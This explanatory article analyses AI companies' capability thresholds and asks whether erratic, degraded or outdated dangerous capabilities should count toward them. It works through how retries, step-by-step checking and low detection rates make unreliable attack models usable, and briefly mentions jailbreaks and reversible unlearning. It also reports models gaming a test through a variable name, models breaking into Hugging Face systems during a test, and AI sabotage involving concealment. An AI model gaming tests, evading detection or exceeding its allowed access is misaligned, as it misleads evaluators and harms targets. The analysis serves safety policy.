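# Should dangerous-capability thresholds count degraded, outdated or unreliable capabilities?

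## What is a capability threshold, and how can a capability fall short of being usable?

A capability threshold is a preset level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards for an artificial intelligence (AI) model. AI companies write most of these frameworks to describe how they will handle severe risks from their own models, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on computer networks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published safety policies it catalogued.

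A typical threshold is a conditional promise. In an example from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer promises to tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time if its model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

That wording leaves several cases unclear. A model might manage a dangerous task once in twenty attempts, or only when a trained virologist asks the questions. It might have succeeded until its developer retrained it, or it might succeed only against software that was current two years ago. In each case, it could be true both that the model has the ability and that nobody is about to do harm with it.

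### What the threshold does

Crossing a capability threshold triggers a duty even if nobody predicts harm, just as a building code can require sprinklers above a certain floor area without anyone expecting a fire. Bengio and colleagues describe how several AI developers applied heightened safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. The developers had not concluded that the models would cause a disaster, or even that they had the capability in question.

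The term "capability threshold" has two senses. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined it for respondents as a threshold on capabilities together with adequate safeguards, but noted that other people apply it to capabilities alone and treat safeguards as the response when a model crosses the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses the narrower sense, which is also more convenient here because it separates what a model can do from what its developer has done about it.

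Regulators also use compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure early in development, but it is only a rough guide to danger, as are other measures taken during training. One of these is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on a general index of capability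 (137 against 149). A limit on loss alone would have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider this the most principled kind of limit, but think AI companies cannot yet rely on it because their risk estimates are too poor. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes much the same view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes capability as a compromise because it is a closer proxy for risk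 than compute is and is easier to measure than risk.

So capability is a stand-in, and the distance between the stand-in and the real thing is where the trouble with weak capabilities begins. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. A capability test bears mostly on P, and on P under laboratory conditions. It reveals little about N, which depends on how many people want to cause the harm and can get hold of the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies which ask only whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and never how likely that is, may set their thresholds too strictly.

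### Four shortfalls

Reliability here means the share of attempts at a task that succeed under stated conditions. An unreliable capability works only some of the time, as when a coding model repairs a given fault in four runs out of ten and breaks something else in the other six.

Published success rates can hide whether a model lacks a capability or has it unreliably. At the end of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from under 5 per cent in late 2023. Such an average could come from a model that always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, or from one that solves most of them occasionally. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates these cases with a made-up model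 that attempts each of ten tasks four times. At first the model solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. If it then loses the ability to solve three of the nine, the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time both fall from 90 to 60 per cent. If it instead becomes erratic, the share it solves at least once stays at 90 per cent while the share it solves every time drops to zero. An evaluator worried about misuse should want to know which has happened, because the erratic model can still solve each of the nine tasks some of the time.

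Other capabilities are usable only by experts. For example, a model might help a trained biologist work out why a cell culture keeps dying, but not help a novice who can't describe the problem in the right terms or tell which of the suggested causes fits. Evaluators can test whether a model helps novices by having them attempt a harmless simulation of a dangerous task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often they succeed. The improvement over a stated alternative, such as internet search, is called uplift. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum outlines a test of this kind for a biological attack.

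A capability is degraded when the model itself has become worse at it. A developer may cause this deliberately through "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove particular knowledge. For example, a model that once gave correct steps for growing a virus might give muddled ones after unlearning. Bengio and colleagues note that the effects of current unlearning methods may not last and that these methods can impair other abilities. Later training for another purpose can also damage a capability, as can compressing the model by storing its learned numbers with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A model that merely refuses to answer is a different case, because the capability may be intact.

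A capability can also become outdated because the world changes while the model stays the same. Defences can improve. If a model writes attack code for a flaw that the software's maker has since fixed, the code fails against anyone who installed the fix. Better tools can also become available, but this does much less to make the old model safe, because it still works as well as it did before. Its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds given the other systems and tools already available, falls because an attacker would now choose something else.

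Each shortfall acts on a different part of the expected-harm formula, and a different change could undo it.

| Shortfall | Effect on expected harm | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Lowers P for each attempt | More attempts, with some way to recognise a success |
| Hard to use | Lowers N, because fewer people can make a serious attempt | An expert accomplice, or simpler tools built around the model |
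| Degraded | Lowers P until someone repairs the model | Further training, or an undamaged copy |
| Outdated by defences | Lowers P against updated targets | A new method, or a target that never updated |
| Outdated by better tools | Leaves the old model's own P and h alone; lowers only what it adds | Loss of access to the better tools |

The shortfalls also vary independently. An old model may write a working attack every time, but only for one obsolete program, while a new model may find new flaws in current software in only one run out of fifteen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models on two sets of tasks, in which two years of gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper defines reliability more broadly than success rate, and includes, among other things, whether a model behaves the same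 way on repeated runs. It scores this consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so a model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A weak model can therefore be consistent within its range while a much stronger one is not, and a model's release date is a poor guide to how often it will work.

### Possession, usability and recoverability

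Under the loosest standard, nominal possession, a capability counts if it exists or someone has demonstrated it at least once, even if it works poorly. Machine-learning researchers often use something close to this. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) treats a question as within a model's capability if the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt exceeds a small cut-off, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) measures capability by at least one success in several attempts, and reliability by success in all of them. A model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only about a 34 per cent chance of succeeding in all three.

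Present usability is a stricter condition, because it requires that the actor can achieve the harmful result now, with the skill, money and tools they actually have. Evaluators can't judge this from the AI model alone. They also need a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what help they would need.

Consider an invented model called Heron, whose developer tests it on a replica of a company network. Specialists have built the software that connects Heron to the network, the programs on the network are eighteen months old, and Heron gains full control in 2 of 50 runs. Under nominal possession the result counts, since Heron has broken into a company network twice. Now suppose the threat model describes a small criminal gang that has no such specialists and whose targets install security fixes every month, and the gang fails to break into any of their networks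 with Heron. The same result does not count under present usability, which is about whether this gang can use the capability now, so both readings of the test are correct.

Suppose next that the developer trains the attack skill out of Heron before release, and that 50 fresh runs all fail. The skill may still be there. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies a standard statistical rule under which zero successes in n attempts still allow a true success rate as high as about 3/n, or 2.3 per cent for 128 attempts. For Heron's 50 runs the figure is 6 per cent. Recoverability, meaning how much time, money and skill it takes to turn a degraded capability back into a working one, matters more than this statistical uncertainty. If a competent programmer could restore Heron's skill over a weekend for a few hundred dollars, today's failure rate is a poor guide to the danger, because the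 gang could hire the programmer. The suppression gives real protection if restoration would take a research team half a year. Recoverability matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall them.

A model that reliably shows a capability in a test may not be able to use it under real conditions. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that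 favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, the security fixes dated from before September 2026, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

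In that case, the models clearly have the capability, at least nominally. The test did not measure whether a criminal could do the same with the public version of the model against a staffed security team, or how much the models can do at their best. AISI said better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could all improve the results. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and when evaluators stop it early, a test can show less than a determined attacker would get.

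### Two kinds of error

A threshold can count a capability that would have done no harm, or it can miss one that is dangerous.

Counting a harmless capability toward a threshold wastes money and time, and it keeps a useful model from people with good reasons to use it, including the biologists and network defenders whose work looks most like misuse. It can also reduce a company's lead over its competitors. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter piece hostile to Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Precaution in general has these drawbacks, whether or not the capability was dangerous. Their size depends on what the threshold requires, since a false alarm does much less harm if it leads to another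 round of testing than if it halts a release. Bengio and colleagues add that governments risk entrenching measures that do not work.

The harm from a missed capability falls mainly on other people. Laws in California and New York define catastrophic risk by reference to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Capabilities are also easy to miss when models improve quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

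Developers bear much of the burden of a false alarm but relatively little of the harm from a missed crossing, so they have a motive to err towards missing one. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models had crossed a threshold accepted the risk of a false alarm instead. They may never learn whether the safeguards were needed, since they would see a year without incidents whether the safeguards had worked or the models had been harmless all along.

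## What do current AI frameworks count?

The developers that added safeguards in 2025 applied thresholds they had written themselves, and the wording left much to their judgment. None of the thresholds in the leading frameworks sets a minimum success rate for a capability to count. A typical threshold describes a user and a result, linked by a verb such as "help", "enable" or "automate", and readers have to work out how reliable the result must be.

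### Who must be able to do what

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two levels in each area. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches the Critical level if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough. It was still classifying new models under the framework in September 2026.

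Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for the automation of research. The consequences of crossing a threshold are less strict than they once were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Its firmest commitments to delay now depend on how far ahead it is and what its competitors are doing.

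The table sets out the main thresholds in the two documents.

| Threshold | Assumed user | Result | Condition on cost, speed or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Creates a known threat | None |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole engineering cycle itself | None |
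| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Not specified | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale | None, beyond what "scaling" implies |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | At most, someone who sets a goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | None |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | OpenAI itself | Fully automates AI research | One sign is a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
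| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploy it | None |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Does what would otherwise take a rare specialist | Example team has millions of dollars |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Nobody; the AI system acts | Makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | People rely heavily on the system and give it wide access |
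| Anthropic, automated research | Anthropic itself | Replaces all its researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Replacement may cost up to five times as much |

OpenAI and Anthropic assume almost the same novice weapon-maker, but OpenAI's novice only has to create a biological or chemical threat, while Anthropic's must also deploy a weapon. A model that reliably helped a biology graduate grow a pathogen, but was useless on how to spread it, would appear to cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. The difference may be smaller in practice. When Anthropic summarised its tests of a later model, Mythos 5.1, it described this capability as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, and the description did not mention deployment.

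The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the expected-harm formula. Its threshold for weapons of mass destruction is met when a model helps actors with low to medium resources in a way that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Read literally, this includes a capability that rarely works if enough people would try it, and may exclude a reliable one if almost nobody would. The framework gives no figure for how much expected harm is enough.

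Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 first identifies catastrophic outcomes, then the steps that lead to them. A model is Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network. It is High if it gives significant help without enabling the whole scenario. An unreliable model could fall into either class, depending on whether "enable" means making the scenario possible or making it likely.

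The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets the companies that sign it set their own thresholds. They must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, and their evaluators must try to elicit capabilities as well as realistic misusers could. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the code and a Californian law. The framework's top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, so the regulation has not supplied the missing success rates either.

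### Phrases that bring usability in

No threshold states a success rate, but several are worded so that a capability counts only if somebody could use it. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons uses the phrase "significantly help", which requires an evaluator to consider the user and the model together. OpenAI's equivalent, "meaningful counterfactual assistance", also requires the evaluator to compare a novice's results with what the same person could have done using the tools of 2021. Neither company specifies how much the person's chances must improve.

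For new weapons, Anthropic's test is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Its example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model meets the test if this team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This implies a standard of reliability but doesn't give a number. Specialists make mistakes too, so a model that errs about as often as they do could replace one. A model that mixes a few brilliant suggestions with many plausible bad ones is a worse substitute, because the team would hire a specialist partly to tell good ideas from bad.

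Anthropic's most explicit allowance for cost is in its threshold for automated research, which counts models that could fully replace its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", defined as within a factor of five. Repeated attempts cost money, so this also loosely limits how unreliable a model can be. If one attempt costs as much as paying a person to do the task, a model that succeeds once in five attempts just meets the cost limit, assuming checking the results is free. If an attempt costs a tenth as much, the success rate could fall to one in fifty. The replacement must also be complete, so a model that never succeeds at some essential part of the research does not qualify, however cheap it is. Google DeepMind's similar threshold, for automating any of its AI research teams, requires approximately comparable costs and so leaves less room for retries.

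OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is mostly about breadth. With no human intervention, the model must be able to develop zero-day exploits of every severity, and it must do so for "many" critical systems that are in real use and well defended. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model that finds only minor flaws, or attacks only neglected software, does not meet the threshold. The wording does not specify how many systems count as "many" or whether the model may fail on most of its attempts. The High threshold is more relevant to reliability, though indirectly. It concerns bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and an attack that almost always fails, or is very expensive each time, does little to remove a bottleneck.

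Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to counting present usability. It appears in a table headed "Capability or usage threshold" and covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. These systems need only "moderate capacity" to act on their own and conceal it. The same model could therefore cross the threshold when an AI company uses it to help train its successor, but not when an office uses it to format spreadsheets.

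OpenAI's governance framework refers to reliability in its middle tiers for two risks. The examples for cyber risk include "consistency in operations", and the tier for loss of control includes an ability to "reliably evade detection". Anthropic uses "reliably" to describe attacks on its safeguards, not the dangerous capabilities themselves. For the more dangerous capabilities, it says even well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to reliably jailbreak a model (get round its refusals with specially written prompts).

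### An erratic model under two readings

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, builds a successor and runs it thirty times on each of twenty widely used, well-defended programs. Nobody guides the new Heron after giving it the goal. On each program, it finds an unknown flaw and writes a working attack in one run, and the other twenty-nine runs produce nothing useful.

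One careful reader of OpenAI's framework would class Heron as Critical, because "can" usually describes what is possible and Heron has succeeded on twenty hardened systems without human help. Another reader would object that people rarely use "can" so generously. They would not normally say that a locksmith who opened one lock in thirty can open locks. This reader might add that if a person has to sort through the thirty runs to find the one that worked, the process does involve human intervention. The two readers agree on the test results but would impose very different duties, because the Critical level halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

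The case changes if Heron gives a novice biological advice that is right one time in thirty. Software can often check whether an attack on a program worked, by looking for a file that only a successful intruder could read. The novice has no such check and may lose weeks acting on a wrong answer. A reader could consistently count the cyber model but not the biological one, since OpenAI's biology threshold requires that the model's assistance "enables" the novice to create the threat.

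OpenAI's scoring tends to count capabilities that work only some of the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one cyber test of the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ended in control of the target program. In another set of tests, the security company Irregular found that Astra completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. OpenAI published both figures, but its threshold does not specify which one an evaluator should use.

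### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Developers deal with much of this ambiguity by requiring themselves to show that a model has not crossed a threshold, rather than that it has. OpenAI says it first runs tests that are quick to repeat, each with a score chosen in advance as a warning level. A low score can help rule out a capability. If the score is high, OpenAI looks at evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, because the score alone does not establish that the model has the capability. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

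Under this practice, developers count capabilities that may exist as well as those that someone has demonstrated. The practice also affects how they handle refusals, which can hide an intact capability. In its biological tests of Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper bound on what the model could do. This was deliberately cautious, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra's raw score was 63 per cent, below the warning level of 80 per cent, which was based on experts' answers. Counting refusals as successes raised the score to 90 per cent. Astra passed the warning level on three of four such tests, including this one, and OpenAI classed it as High as a precaution, while noting that later laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

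Anthropic moved in the same direction in October 2024. According to its policy's change log, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. When it cannot make that case, it may take a middle course, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It judged that the model had not crossed its research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage instead of relying on that judgement alone.

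#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first acted on this principle for weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold then in force covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

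Part of the evidence came from a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. The difference is large, but a better written plan is still some way from a weapon. Anthropic judged the result close enough to its level of concern that it could not dismiss the risk. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, did less well, and Anthropic kept it under the existing safeguards.

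Opus 4's stricter package, called AI Safety Level 3, had one part aimed at misuse and another at theft of the model. For misuse, Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic had outlined the other layers in October 2024: checks on who gets fuller access, slower and more thorough monitoring after the event, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

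In the same month, Anthropic also narrowed the security part so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote in its change log that the weapons threat depended on many people getting hold of an unguarded model. It reasoned that a jailbreak anyone could copy was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model made little difference to the risk. Anthropic thus used an estimate of how many people would make an attempt, the N of the expected-harm formula, to decide which safeguards to apply, though the threshold itself contains no such number.

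Nine months later the question was still open. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Anthropic counts the safeguards as a success because they proved feasible at a reasonable cost, but it complains that a company acting on uncertainty has a weak argument for persuading governments and competitors to do the same. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that its model did have the capability, though it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons.

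#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI moved much faster from suspicion to classification with Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced that it could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had gone above High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate steps, including isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model, and monitoring of all Astra's tool use. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready.

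OpenAI was already tightening its security because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both events, so it is unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It estimated that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitored. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, part of the delay and extra computing would have resulted from a false alarm.

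On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

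The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra took 29 hours to break through a browser's defences. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account, also within 12 hours.

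Whether this meets the threshold as written is debatable. OpenAI's experts described successes against one browser and one operating system, which is a small sample of the "many" critical systems the threshold requires, and gave no success rate for either attack. Irregular's tests provided broader evidence. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could have left Astra at High on this evidence.

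OpenAI's own summary of the threshold is also a little looser than the original. *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many "well-protected systems", but omits the original's references to all severity levels and critical systems. The broader reading still seems reasonable, because the attacks worked on current software and OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. In effect, OpenAI counted what Astra had achieved at least once with good tools.

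OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after classing the model as Critical. It first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Critical rating delayed the release and restricted who could use which parts of the model, but did not prevent the release.

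### Why the thresholds contain so few numbers

Outside reviewers have criticised this looseness. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The most common failings included setting no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability thresholds at which a company would stop development. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52 per cent.

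The criticism matters most for erratic models. If a threshold doesn't specify a success rate, a developer can decide what "can" means after seeing the results, when it already knows which interpretation would delay a release. The decisions on Opus 4 and Astra were both cautious, but the wording would have allowed the opposite choice in each case.

Anthropic replies that the evidence cannot yet support more precision. It wrote in February 2026 that its preset levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that the science of evaluation could not give decisive answers. Its earlier policy included a numerical safety margin between current models and the next threshold, but Anthropic dropped this in 2024 because nobody could confidently predict how large the margin should be. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that, without detailed tests, two companies may have very different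 ideas of a good risk assessment.

OpenAI attaches numbers to individual tests rather than to its thresholds, which makes the numbers easier to change. Some are based on human experts' scores. Others are rougher. For several new biology tests, OpenAI chose a warning level after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and noted each time that the choice was difficult. Tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI retired one on protein binding partly because early versions of Astra had used a variable name in the test's software to infer how many correct answers to expect. If a framework had written a pass mark for that test into its threshold, the number would have become meaningless.

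This is a good argument against putting test scores into a framework, but a weaker one against stating a success rate for the harmful result, such as the share of novices who could complete a task with the model's help. That rate would keep its meaning after a test stopped being useful, although measuring it would still be slow and expensive.

Using a number does not settle the disagreement either, as Anthropic's research threshold shows. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the combined effect would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). It must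 also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the change, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Anthropic revised this definition twice between April and July 2026. It explained that readers could have taken the February wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve than a doubling of progress. In July, it excluded cases in which AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress.

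Even with the revised version, people who knew the evidence well disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of that report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from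 the public evidence that it looked as if the threshold had already been crossed.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, in a filing for its sale of shares. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Counting expected doublings lets a company prepare before the evidence arrives, which makes sense when measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it. But the threshold can then count a capability no existing model has, based on forecasts that Anthropic has not published in enough detail for outsiders to check.

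## How often must a capability work before it is dangerous?

The success rate at which a capability becomes dangerous depends on what happens after a failure, so no single rate would fill the gap in these thresholds. An attacker who can see that an attempt failed, and can easily and safely try again, needs a much less reliable model than an attacker with only one chance.

### Trying again

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, so that one failure makes the next no more likely, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

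1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 10 per cent, 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, an attacker needs roughly 3/p attempts, where p is the success rate. That is about 30 attempts at a success rate of 10 per cent and 300 at 1 per cent.

Heron, the invented hacking model, wrote a working attack on each program in one run out of thirty. If that is its true success rate, another 90 runs against one of those programs would have a 95 per cent chance of producing another working attack. For someone who can leave it running over a weekend, Heron is nearly as useful as a model that works every time.

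All this assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. If the novice who gets one correct piece of biological advice in thirty chooses at random, his chance of choosing a right answer stays at one in thirty however many he collects. A rough test helps less than one might expect. Suppose a friend with some training approves every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. On average, one answer in thirty is right and 29 are wrong. The friend approves the right one and about three of the wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the approved answers are right. If the friend wrongly approved only one in a hundred, the share would rise to 78 per cent with no change to the model.

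Many harmful plans have several steps. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, works 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). But if the attacker can tell whether each step worked and try it up to three times, each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.1³), and the whole plan works 99 per cent of the time.

The timing of the attacker's checks matters even more with a weaker model. Suppose each of the ten steps succeeds half the time. An attacker who learns only at the end whether the plan worked needs 1,024 complete runs on average, while one who can check each step before going on needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. An evaluator who scores only complete, uninterrupted runs could therefore report a success rate of about one in a thousand for a model that a patient person could steer to the goal fairly quickly.

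### Getting caught

Failures may also attract attention. Suppose that defenders catch each failed attempt with probability d, and that catching one ends the attacker's campaign. Each attempt then has three possible results: it succeeds, with probability p; it fails and ends the campaign, with probability (1 − p)d; or it fails without anyone noticing, and the attacker is back where he started. Only the first two results settle the matter, so the chance that the campaign eventually succeeds is

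p / (p + (1 − p)d)

A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, and keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, has an 18 per cent chance of success if defenders catch half of all failures, 53 per cent if they catch a tenth, and 92 per cent if they catch one in a hundred.

The table applies these formulas in reverse. It gives the success rate at which an attacker has an even chance of reaching the goal.

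| Situation | Success rate needed per attempt or step |
|---|---|
| 1,000 free attempts, and the attacker can recognise a success | 0.07% |
| 20 free attempts, and the attacker can recognise a success | 3.4% |
| Unlimited attempts, defenders catch 1% of failures | 1% |
| Unlimited attempts, defenders catch 10% of failures | 9% |
| Unlimited attempts, defenders catch 50% of failures | 33% |
| One attempt | 50% |
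| Twenty steps in a row, with no second try at any of them | 97% |

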